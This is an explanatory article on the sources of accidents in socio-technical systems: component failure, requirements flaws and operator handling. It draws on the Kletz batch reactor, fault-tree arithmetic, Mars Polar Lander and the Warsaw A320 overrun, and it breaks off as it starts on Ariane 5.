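# Sources of accidents in complex socio-technical systems: component failure, requirements flaws and operator handling

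## Accident, hazard, failure and cause: the basic terms

Safety engineering tries to keep technical systems from killing or injuring people or causing other serious losses. It developed around factories, aircraft, chemical plants and weapons, and it now also covers systems that software largely controls. When such a system causes harm, investigators usually blame parts that broke, requirements that asked for the wrong behaviour, or people who handled the system badly. Engineers have long disagreed about which of these matters most, partly because some use words such as "failure" and "cause" narrowly and others use them loosely.

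### The batch reactor

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, described the accident in October 1981 in the safety newsletter he wrote for the company ICI. The Institution of Chemical Engineers archives the issue as *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. The plant, which belonged to another company, had a batch reactor, a vessel that makes a chemical one load at a time. Catalyst added to the vessel drove the reaction, which gave off heat. Cooling water flowing through a reflux condenser carried the heat away. A computer controlled both the catalyst and the water.

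The programmers had told the computer to leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred on the plant. When a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By chance, it had added catalyst to the vessel moments earlier and had barely started to raise the cooling-water flow, so the flow stayed low. The operators investigated the gearbox and found that the oil level was normal and the signal was false. By then the reactor had overheated, the relief valve had lifted, and the reactor's contents had escaped into the atmosphere.

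Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has used this accident for years to argue that harm can occur without anything breaking. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, retell it and conclude that no component failed, since all of them, including the software, worked as specified. That is true of the computer, the program and the relief valve, but doubtful for the oil-level signal, which their version does not describe as false. Kletz does not say what produced the signal, but an instrument that shows low oil when the level is normal has presumably failed, and a better one would have prevented the accident that day.

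Preventing the false low-oil signal would not have made the plant safe, because a correct signal at the same moment would also have frozen the cooling-water flow. Kletz emphasised what he called faults of analysis. A team had studied the plant's hazards by asking what would follow from changes such as more flow, less pressure or loss of power, but its members had never learned how the computer worked. They treated it as a "black box", a device they trusted to do what they wanted without needing to know how.

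### Accidents, hazards, failures and faults

An *accident*, or *loss*, is an unintended event that causes harm which the people concerned regard as unacceptable. This wording follows *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), which includes lost equipment, money, information and missions as well as deaths and injuries. Someone has to judge whether the harm is unacceptable. At the reactor, the accident was the release, but a company that regarded occasional discharges through a relief valve as routine might not have recorded an accident.

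A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, gives the example of a runaway reaction in a chemical plant. In Kletz's story, the hazard was a vessel that held fresh catalyst and had too little cooling water. If an operator had opened the water valve by hand in the first minutes, the hazard would have ended without an accident.

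A *component failure* occurs when a part stops doing what it was specified to do. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. By the same reasoning, a program that carries out a dangerous instruction exactly has not failed.

A *fault* is a defect in a part, a program or a design, whether or not it has had any effect yet. Unlike a failure, which is an event, a fault is a condition that can last for years. Kletz compared software faults to time-bombs that wait for the right combination of freak conditions. The word is also used more loosely. The reactor's program treated any abnormal signal as a "fault", and Kletz applied the word to a design team's misunderstanding.

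All these terms apply to people and organisations as well as machinery. The people who wrote the blanket rule, the team that studied the plant and the operators who went to look at the gearbox were all part of the system meant to keep the reactor cool. Engineers call this a *socio-technical system*, meaning technology together with the people, procedures, organisations and rules that make it work. Leveson and Stephanopoulos extend it upwards from the operators through company management to insurers, regulators and legislators.

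### Safety and reliability

*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is the absence of accidents. Engineers often try to make systems safe by making them reliable, assuming that accidents won't happen if nothing fails.

A system can easily have reliability without safety, or the reverse. A chemical plant that makes its product every day while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. A lift that stops and locks whenever its controller picks up a doubtful signal is unreliable, but it does not drop its passengers. Sometimes improving one property reduces the other. A stronger pressure tank will rupture less often, but when it does, the pressure inside will be higher and the damage may be worse.

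Safety also differs from reliability in that it depends on the system around a component. An engineer can test a single valve on a bench and state how reliable it is. But Leveson argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that no one can judge whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it will go into and what the other parts of that plant will do. Likewise, a software module that has caused no problems in one system may be dangerous in another.

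Leveson's book concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The examples of the lift and the leaking plant prove that this is logically correct, but it is easy to read too much into it as practical advice. When a part's failure would create a hazard, making that part more reliable makes the system safer. Leveson wrote in 2026 that many losses still result from component failures, but she claims that other kinds of cause have grown in number and importance since computers took over control.

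### Three candidate sources

Kletz's newsletter contains an example of each commonly blamed cause of accidents. The first is component failure, as defined above. On one ICI plant, a microprocessor should have switched off all its output signals when the power failed for more than 20 seconds, but it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps.

A *requirements flaw* exists when the specified behaviour is itself unsafe, incomplete or based on a false assumption, so a part can meet its specification and still cause harm. The reactor's blanket rule is a clear example because it lacked the constraint, given in Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City*, that water must flow to the condenser whenever catalyst goes into the reactor.

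*Operator handling* covers what people do when they run, supervise, maintain or override a system, including their mistakes. During a power failure at another plant, a computer printed a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed that the operator would immediately press the shutdown button, but he watched the list print and wondered what to do. Kletz refused to blame him, arguing that anyone with too much information may do nothing. One could equally attribute the incident to the designers' false assumption.

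The categories partly overlap, and a single accident can contain all of them, because they sit at different points in the same sequence. Parts fail, the requirements determine what the rest of the system does next, and the operators then act on what the instruments and alarms show them. At the reactor, the system applied a bad rule to a false signal, and the alarm that followed directed the operators to a gearbox when the trouble was in the vessel. Leveson reports that this mixture is usual in present-day losses.

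### Conditions, factors and "the" cause

If all three were present, which of them caused the accident depends on what "cause" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

A *necessary condition* of an accident is something without which it would not have happened. In the reactor accident, the false signal, the blanket rule and the coincidence with the catalyst were each necessary for the release. This test is useful, but it doesn't rank the conditions, since they all meet it equally.

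A *contributing factor* makes an accident more likely or more severe, though the accident might have happened without it. A presentation on the website of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives the standard example of smoking and lung cancer. Not all smokers get lung cancer, and some people who get it don't smoke. If a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect, smoking would not count as a cause of lung cancer. Many organisational influences on accidents are contributing factors. For example, a better hazard study might or might not have caught the reactor's blanket rule.

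"The" cause of an accident is one item that somebody has picked from the conditions and factors behind it. Investigators often call this item the root cause and the others contributory causes. A person's purpose can justify the choice, and a different purpose would justify a different choice from the same facts. For example, a court that must decide who pays has a reason to single out one party, while a maintenance manager has a reason to single out the part he can replace. Leveson therefore goes slightly too far in finding no basis for the distinction between root and contributory causes.

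Under the heading "Operator neglect or design error?", Kletz describes a tank 43 metres across that was sucked in because a waxy deposit had almost sealed the wire mesh over its three vents. The accident fits both descriptions, since nobody had ever cleaned the vents, and the tank's conical roof was steep and had no handrail.

A larger case is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to fly an approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo, then typed the letter R into the flight management computer. R called up a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these two events. Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them:

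- the pilot hurried and did not check what the change did to the flight path;
- the captain entered the name without the normal verification by the other pilot;
- the approach chart identified Rozo as R, while the computer required the full name;
- the computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
- the airline had not trained its crews on duplicate beacon names;
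- the company that supplied both the charts and the database had not told airlines how they differed;
- no single international standard governed such databases.

All seven statements can be true at once. An investigator who reports only the first will attribute the accident to operator handling, while one who reports only the third or fourth will attribute it to a flaw in design or requirements.

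### Where to stop tracing back

Each of those explanations raises further questions, such as why there was no international standard and why the reactor's design team did not ask what the computer would do. Tracing causes back has no natural end, so investigators have to choose where to stop. That choice, which Leveson calls the *stopping rule*, strongly influences what is recorded as the cause of the accident.

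According to Leveson, investigators tracing an accident backward tend to pick as the root cause an event that is a familiar explanation, departs from some standard, is politically acceptable as a cause, or is the first one they reach with a known cure. Sometimes they stop because they lack the information to go further. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error and risk, suggested that the search so often stops at an operator because it is hard to continue the trace "through" a human being. Investigators can cut open a cracked bolt in a laboratory, but to find out why a person did something, they have to reconstruct what that person saw and believed, sometimes after the person has died.

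The purpose of an inquiry also affects how far it traces causes. If the aim is to assign blame, the search can end as soon as it reaches someone to blame. After a US Army helicopter was shot down by friendly fire over northern Iraq in 1994, the official report noted that its pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone. An independent account went one step further back and found that the pilots had followed orders, because the American commander of the operation had made an exception for helicopters.

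Stopping the search for causes early can also leave the hazard in place. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it, and the pilot landed safely only because he had taught himself to steer with the engines. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door, although the door could look properly shut from outside when it was not. The company made only a change intended to stop handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died. The American aviation regulator did not order modifications that removed the hazard until after this second accident.

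Kletz advised looking beyond the first cause, layer by layer, as if peeling an onion. He illustrated this with a small fire that began when workers burned seized bolts off a pump and a spark set light to a nearby drain. The first layer of recommendations was to cover the drain properly and test the air outside the cover. The second was to avoid having to burn off bolts, for instance by using a lubricant to stop them seizing. The third concerned the managers, who had not asked why everyone had drifted into covering drains with cheaper polythene when works instructions called for flameproof sheets.

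Acting on the deeper layers prevents more accidents, since a manager who notices polythene sheets will probably notice other things. But the deeper layers are harder to establish. Physical evidence can show that a spark lit the drain, while investigators have to infer whether inattentive management contributed to this fire, and if they go back far enough they can find some management weakness behind almost any accident.

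How far back an investigator traces the causes of an accident, and what they look for, depends on their *accident model*, a general theory of how accidents happen. Every investigator has one, even if only as a habit of mind, and Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, warns that it can filter which causes they consider. Fault-tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to combinations of basic events, suits an investigator who expects to find failures. STAMP, Leveson's own model, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, so investigators who use it look at requirements, feedback and management.

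This complicates the question of which source is most common, because a count of causes depends on where each investigator stopped. An investigator who stopped at the reactor's operators would have counted the accident as human error, and another who went on to the program would have counted it as a requirements flaw. The question still needs an answer, because an auditor with limited time has to decide what to examine. If most accidents begin with broken parts, the auditor should spend most of that time on test results and maintenance records. If they begin with requirements, sound equipment may not make a plant any safer, and the auditor should examine the assumptions behind the specifications. If they begin with people, the auditor still has to decide whether to examine the people or the alarms, instructions and working conditions they were given.

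## Component failure and fault-tree analysis

Auditors can use records of how often parts break to estimate how often a whole system will fail, using fault-tree analysis. The method works best when the failures are physical and independent.

### Random failures and systematic faults

A *random failure*, such as a seized pump bearing, results from wear, corrosion, breakage or some other physical process, and nobody can predict when a particular part will fail this way. A *systematic fault* is a mistake in the design, program, manufacture or instructions that takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The batch reactor's rule about freezing the controls was a systematic fault, and so are requirements flaws, programming errors and bad batches of steel.

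Large numbers of similar parts fail at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists such rates. Pumps fail to start about once in 1,000 demands, and emergency diesel generators about three times in 100. For parts that can fail at any moment, Vesely and colleagues assume a constant rate λ per hour, so the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). When that probability is below about 0.1, it is close to λt. The formula leaves out the extra failures of new and worn-out parts, and Vesely and colleagues wanted only the right order of magnitude from it.

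Systematic faults have no comparable rate. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of methods for checking nuclear plant control systems, Teikari (2014) points out that software is deterministic and therefore either correct or incorrect. A faulty program might run for ten years without trouble and then fail twice in an afternoon because the triggering conditions happened to arise twice.

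### Redundancy and independence

*Redundancy* means installing more parts than the job needs, so that the system survives the loss of one. For example, two amplifiers can work in parallel, with either able to carry the signal. If each fails independently with probability 1 in 1,000, both fail with probability 1 in 1,000,000, so adding the second amplifier makes losing the signal 1,000 times less likely.

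The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one amplifier makes the failure of the other no more likely. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If whatever stops amplifier A always stops B too, the last term equals 1 and the second amplifier adds nothing.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause disables several parts that the designers assumed would fail independently. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's revision of the nuclear manual, gives the example of workers who installed several check valves backwards. Nobody tested the valves afterwards, so the mistake went unnoticed. Similarly, one technician can miscalibrate every sensor in a set, or one burst steam pipe can disable a whole panel of instruments.

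Redundancy does not protect against a systematic fault that all the copies share. Two computers running the same program will produce the same error at the same moment. A second pump from a different manufacturer would protect against a casting defect in the first, but not against a flood that reached both.

### How to build a fault tree

Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived fault-tree analysis (FTA) in 1962, according to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for its engineers and managers. Ericson (2000), in the training slides *Fault Tree Analysis*, credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell and dates it to about 1961. The US Air Force wanted to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Engineers could not estimate the chance of an accidental launch by counting past ones, but they could count failures of switches and relays and work out which combinations would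 cause a launch. Boeing later analysed the entire missile system with only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

The analyst first chooses the *top event*, the unwanted event that the tree will explain. For a nuclear plant it might be "no spray from the containment spray system when demanded". A top event that is too general makes the tree unmanageable, and one that is too specific leaves too much of the system out of the tree. Each event description must state what goes wrong and when, as in "motor fails to start when power is applied".

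Symbols called gates connect each event to the events below it. The event above an *OR gate* occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. For example, a valve may be shut because its mechanism failed, because somebody forgot to reopen it, or because a test is in progress. The event above an *AND gate* occurs only if all the events below it occur. A plant with two diesel generators and a battery, for instance, loses its on-site direct-current power only when all three have failed.

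The analyst works downwards in the smallest possible steps, identifying the immediate causes of each event. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which unit A sends a signal to units B and C. Either of these can trigger D, which then signals E. The top event is "no signal to E", and its immediate cause is that D gives no output. Either D received an input and failed to respond, or it received no input. D receives no input only if both B and C fail to send a signal, so those two events go under an AND gate. An analyst who went straight from "no signal to E" to "no input to D" would miss the possibility that D itself was broken.

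A branch ends in a *basic event*, which the analyst does not break down further. This is usually the failure of a whole pump or valve, since failure records exist at that level. A valve may have over a hundred parts, so a tree could go deeper, but Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts have more often made trees too deep than too shallow.

### Minimal cut sets and the arithmetic

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, but would not be if any one of those events were removed. Analysts find these sets by writing the tree as an equation, with a plus sign for OR and a multiplication sign for AND.

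Suppose that two pumps, A and B, share a power supply, P. Each pump stops if it breaks or if the power fails, and the top event, T, needs both to stop:

T = (A + P) × (B + P) = AB + AP + PB + PP.

PP is simply P, since an event combined with itself is the same event. AP and PB are also redundant, because the power failure is enough without a broken pump. The equation reduces to

T = P + AB.

The minimal cut sets are therefore the power failure alone and the breakdown of both pumps together. Redundancy gives no protection against an event that forms a cut set by itself, and engineers often look for these events before they put in any numbers. Vesely and colleagues find 29 minimal cut sets in one version of their standard example, a pressure tank that may rupture, and five of these sets contain a single event.

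To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the basic events within each minimal cut set, assuming independence, and then adds up the products:

P(top event) ≈ Σ (product of the basic-event probabilities in each minimal cut set).

Teikari describes a fault tree for two pumps, each of which can fail in four ways. Any failure of one pump can combine with any failure of the other, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 minimal cut sets. If each of the eight basic events had a probability of 1 in 100, each cut set would have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the sum would be 0.0016. The exact answer is about 0.00155, slightly lower because the sum double-counts occasions when two cut sets occur together. Vesely and colleagues put the error at no more than about 10 per cent when the total is below 0.1, and it is always an overestimate.

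The products also rank the cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues have found that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event, so an engineer with a limited budget can see where to spend it. The ranking is probably more trustworthy than the total, since an error that affects all the failure rates alike will distort the total much more than the ranking.

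### Failure modes and effects analysis

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from fault-tree analysis, which starts with an unwanted event and traces its possible causes. In an FMEA, the analyst takes one component at a time, lists the ways it can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the system.

Vesely and colleagues apply FMEA to the two parallel amplifiers and find a much higher probability of system failure than 1 in 1,000,000. They suppose that 90 per cent of amplifier failures are open circuits, which do no harm while the other amplifier works. Another 5 per cent are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier disables the whole system. The remaining 5 per cent are other failures, which they treat as equally serious to be cautious. Each amplifier then has a 1 in 10,000 probability of disabling the system by itself, or 2 in 10,000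 for the two together. This is 200 times the figure obtained by simple multiplication, on the assumption that an amplifier can fail only as an open circuit.

An ordinary FMEA does not consider combinations of failures, and engineers cannot make a fault tree by joining several FMEAs together. But they can use an FMEA to check a fault tree for missing events. Vesely and colleagues also warn that doing an FMEA can turn into filling in forms.

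### An illustrative example: two pumps and a controller

This example is illustrative, but its pump failure rate matches the one in the nuclear manual. A plant has two identical emergency cooling pumps, either of which can deliver enough water. A controller starts both. The top event is "no cooling water when the plant needs it".

Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 1,000,000 demands.

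Now suppose that 5 per cent of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a bad batch of seals. This adds a failure path with a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The total probability is about 50 times higher than before, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the same bad seals would stop it too. Stamatelatos and colleagues calculate that, for three components, a common-cause share of only 1 per cent raises the probability of losing all three from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000.

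Finally, suppose that the controller's specification omits one of the conditions under which it must start the pumps, perhaps a loss of cooling while the plant is starting up, and that this condition accounts for 1 per cent of demands. On those occasions no water flows, even though the pumps work and the controller meets its specification.

| Path to "no cooling water" | Calculation | Probability per demand |
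|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail independently | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One cause disables both pumps | 0.05 × 0.001 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Specification never required a start | share of demands omitted | 1 in 100 |

The missing requirement is 200 times as likely to leave the plant without water as the common cause, and 10,000 times as likely as two independent failures. Even perfect pumps would barely reduce the total probability. But the missing requirement appears in the tree only if the analyst thought to include it. Without it, the analyst would report a probability of about 5 in 100,000 for an event that happens about once in 100 demands.

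Vesely and colleagues knew of this danger. They wrote that when a calculation produces an absurdly small number, such as 10⁻¹⁶, the system will fail far more often than that, "in a way not considered". In one of their examples, a system has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 of being out of action in a given month because of hardware failure, but its operators shut it down for five minutes every month to check it. These checks make it unavailable about 1 part in 10,000 of the time, roughly a hundred times as much as the failures they are meant to catch, without any missing requirement or broken part.

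### Do fault trees see only failures?

Critics of fault trees often object that a method that traces combinations of failures will miss accidents in which nothing breaks, which Leveson argues can happen. The method's history gives this objection some support, since Teikari notes that FTA and FMEA date from a time when engineers built systems mainly from mechanical and electrical parts.

Defenders can reply that the manuals distinguish failures from faults and include both in the tree. The manuals use "fault" more broadly than the definition given earlier, so that it also covers a part doing the wrong thing at the wrong time. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that opens without warning because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge did not fail, since it is supposed to open on command, but its opening was a fault. They also cite General Beauregard,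 who sent three successive versions of an order by three messengers during a battle of the American Civil War. All three arrived, but in the wrong order, which affected the battle although no messenger had failed. Stamatelatos and colleagues list human errors and software errors among the events that a tree may contain.

Fault-tree notation can represent a missing requirement. For example, an analyst can write "controller not required to start pumps during start-up" in a box and connect it to an OR gate. It is less clear what would lead the analyst to think of this omission.

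The manuals prompt the analyst to look for three kinds of fault when a component is in the wrong state. In a *primary* fault, the part breaks under conditions it was built for; in a *secondary* fault, it breaks under conditions beyond those; and in a *command* fault, it works properly but receives a wrong or untimely command. For the pumps, the command prompt is useful because it leads the analyst to the controller. The analyst writes "controller sends no start signal" and looks for the same three kinds of fault there. Perhaps a circuit board has failed, the cabinet has overheated, or the temperature sensor has sent no reading. When the cause is the missing requirement, none of these has happened. To find that flaw, the analyst has to compare the specification with everything the plant might need, which none of the prompts explicitly calls for.

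Under a further rule, which Vesely and colleagues call "No Miracles", an analyst must assume that a part works normally if its normal working lets trouble spread, and may not count on a lucky breakdown to stop it. At the batch reactor, an analyst who followed this rule and knew that the computer froze the controls after any alarm would have had to assume that it would do so just after the catalyst went in. But the team that studied the reactor did not know how the computer worked, and a fault tree drawn by the same people would probably have had the same gap. Vesely and colleagues say that a tree can succeed only if the analyst completely understands the system.

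A Korean project that Teikari reviews combined two methods to check the software of a reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Engineers first found suspect parts of the program with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a list of possible deviations, such as a sensor reading that is within range but wrong. They then drew fault trees to trace the error within each suspect part. Ericson similarly tells his students that fault-tree analysis is not a hazard analysis, because it explains an unwanted event that somebody has already identified.

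Analysts also leave out some events that they know can happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that fault trees generally exclude errors of commission, in which a person takes a wrong action rather than omitting a right one, because there is no clear limit to the possible errors and their probabilities are hard to assess. A tree may therefore include an operator forgetting to open a valve, but probably not an operator misunderstanding the situation and shutting down a healthy pump.

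After identifying a possible design error, an analyst still has to assign it a probability. Teikari argues that software errors have no probability in the usual sense, because engineers who knew of an error would correct it, and he concludes that a fault tree for software should omit the calculation. This goes a little too far. The 1 per cent in the pump example measures how often the plant meets the omitted condition, and an engineer could estimate it from operating records. The estimate would help the owner decide whether to keep the plant running until a correction was ready. But the engineer can make it only after finding the flaw, because until then nobody knows which condition to count.

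Human errors are easier to count, at least for routine tasks. Boeing put crews in flight simulators to measure how often they managed a difficult landing, though it described turning human performance into numbers as "slow and sometimes painful". An analyst who has no figure can still leave the event in the tree, where it will appear in the minimal cut sets. But readers who look only at the total may treat an event without a number as having a probability of zero.

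So the objection is wrong about what a fault tree can contain, but largely right about what analysts are likely to include. Experiments comparing fault-tree analysis with STPA, the hazard-analysis method based on STAMP, bear on whether STPA prompts analysts any better.

### Results in aviation and nuclear power

Boeing said that fault trees helped its designers remove or control many of the Minuteman's hazards before they caused accidents, and that the Air Force rated the missile the "safest" of its type. This is weak evidence, because Boeing had built much of the system and was recommending the method. The company began using fault trees on commercial aircraft in about 1966. In 1970 the American aviation regulator adopted probability criteria for failures of aircraft systems, and the method spread through civil aviation because manufacturers needed a way to show that they met the criteria.

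The nuclear industry began using fault trees in the 1970s and relied on them more heavily after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core partly melted. Analysts combine them with event trees, which start from an event such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. The fault trees give the probability that each system will fail. Plant staff also recalculate the trees as new failure data come in, so that they can replace equipment before the risk rises too far.

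Stamatelatos and colleagues claim that these analyses have repeatedly found weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed. Many were combinations of fairly common and almost harmless events, which are hard to spot when each engineer reviews only one system. They also report that some users cut the resources they spent on a system by up to 40 per cent without making the top event more likely, because they could see from the trees which precautions contributed almost nothing. These are practitioners' judgments, and accident rates in both industries also depend on training, materials and many other factors. It is still plausible that the method works well for pumps, valves and relays, which fail often enough to leave good records and whose connections engineers can trace on a drawing.

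Early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back alive, and it was unacceptably low. The result discouraged NASA from further calculations of this kind, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

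## Requirements flaws

In the pump example, the controller's specification left out a condition under which the plant needed water. To find such an omission before an accident, an engineer has to know what a specification must achieve. Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, defined this exactly in the 1990s.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

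Jackson and Zave separate the *machine*, which is the computer and the program that somebody is going to build, from the *environment*, which is the part of the world where its effects matter. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines three kinds of statement:

- A *requirement*, R, is a condition in the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- An *environment assumption*, E, is a condition that holds in the environment whatever the machine does.
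- A *specification*, S, describes how the machine must behave where it meets the environment, in enough detail for a programmer to build it without knowing anything more about that environment.

The specification is adequate if

E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from E and S, with no other knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop at a floor. The program can only control the motor and read a sensor at each floor, not detect the car's exact position, so the engineer relies on facts about the lift. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the program stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car will halt 0.25 inches below the floor. But if an almost empty car coasts for 12 inches, it will halt 3.75 inches too high, and somebody may trip, although nothing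 has broken and the program still meets its specification.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a zoo turnstile as an example. The customer requires that nobody enter without paying and that everyone who has paid be able to enter. The machine cannot detect people entering, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier. Visitors must push the barrier before they enter and cannot push it when it is locked, so the designers can turn a requirement about entries into a rule about when to lock the barrier. They have to check the rule against both requirements, because a permanently locked barrier would satisfy only the first and a permanently open one would satisfy only the second.

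This reasoning fails if an assumption in E is false, if S omits a case that can arise, if the machine can meet one requirement only by violating another, or if engineers move a sound specification to a setting where E no longer holds. In all these cases the program can cause harm even though it meets S, whereas a program with a coding error does not meet S.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander as it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission for NASA, concluded in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that the descent engines had probably shut down 40 metres above the ground.

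Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The system requirements told the software designers to:

- read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant;
- make no use of the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that the project later changed to 40 metres;
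- ignore any sensor that appeared to have failed;
- treat two successive touchdown readings from one sensor as a landing.

The engineers who turned these into a specification for the software left out the rule against using early readings.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. If the program read two such signals in a row, it recorded a touchdown and never cleared the record. At 40 metres the program checked for sensors that were still signalling touchdown, so it treated a sensor whose false signal had ended as healthy. It then stopped the engines because of the recorded touchdown. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

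JPL's tests make this explanation likely. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more always produces two successive touchdown readings. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or longer. But the real lander sent no data during its descent, and SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* warns that other explanations remain possible.

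Whether a part failed depends on which document it is compared with. The sensors behaved as they normally did when the legs unfolded. The program appears to have met the software specification, but it did not meet the system requirements behind it. Accounts of the loss therefore differ. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) emphasised the single line of code that would have cleared the stored touchdown signal. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that a separate assessment blamed "inadequate software design and test". NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) noted that neither the software specification nor the test plans required a check that the program could cope with false signals.

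The missing requirement explains both the missing line of code and why testing did not catch the mistake. JPL notes that the programmers' tests checked only the stated requirements. A broader test in June 1998, in which technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. The technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The flaw came to light when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down.

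### The Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The University of Bielefeld (1996) put the official Polish report online.

An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift. Spoilers and reversers must work promptly on the ground, but they are dangerous in flight. No sensor could directly detect that the aircraft had landed, so the designers specified indirect signs. The spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed, and the brakes needed the wheels to be turning fast enough.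 The crew could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers.

The crew had received warnings of sudden changes in the wind, so they added about 20 knots to their approach speed and banked to the right against an expected crosswind. By then they had a strong tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until the left wheels touched down. According to an engineering analysis on the University of Bielefeld's website, the wheel-speed condition did not unlock them sooner because the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight at that speed, and the tyres slid over the water without spinning up.

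The designers had assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon compress both main landing gear legs or spin up its wheels. They also had to balance prompt reverse thrust after landing against the risk of releasing the reversers on an aircraft that was about to climb away again. If one compressed leg had been enough, the reversers would have worked earlier at Warsaw, but a single bump might also have released them too soon.

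The delay probably mattered. The flight recorder shows an average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, an aircraft braking from the first touchdown, at a ground speed of 170 knots, would have needed roughly 1,800 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres remained. This calculation is rough and the margin is narrow, and the brakes might have gripped less well at the higher speed.

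The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable, although three of its four main tyres were considerably worn, which could have made sliding easier. They attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions, and added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes. They thought the crew could still have abandoned the landing and should have done so. Daniel Jackson (2007), a computer scientist at MIT, uses the accident in his lecture slides to illustrate assumptions about the environment.

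A similar assumption was false in Moscow in 2012. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, describes how a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches detecting weight on the wheels did not operate, and the thrust reversers stayed closed. Believing the reversers had opened, the pilots increased engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

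### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The inquiry chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

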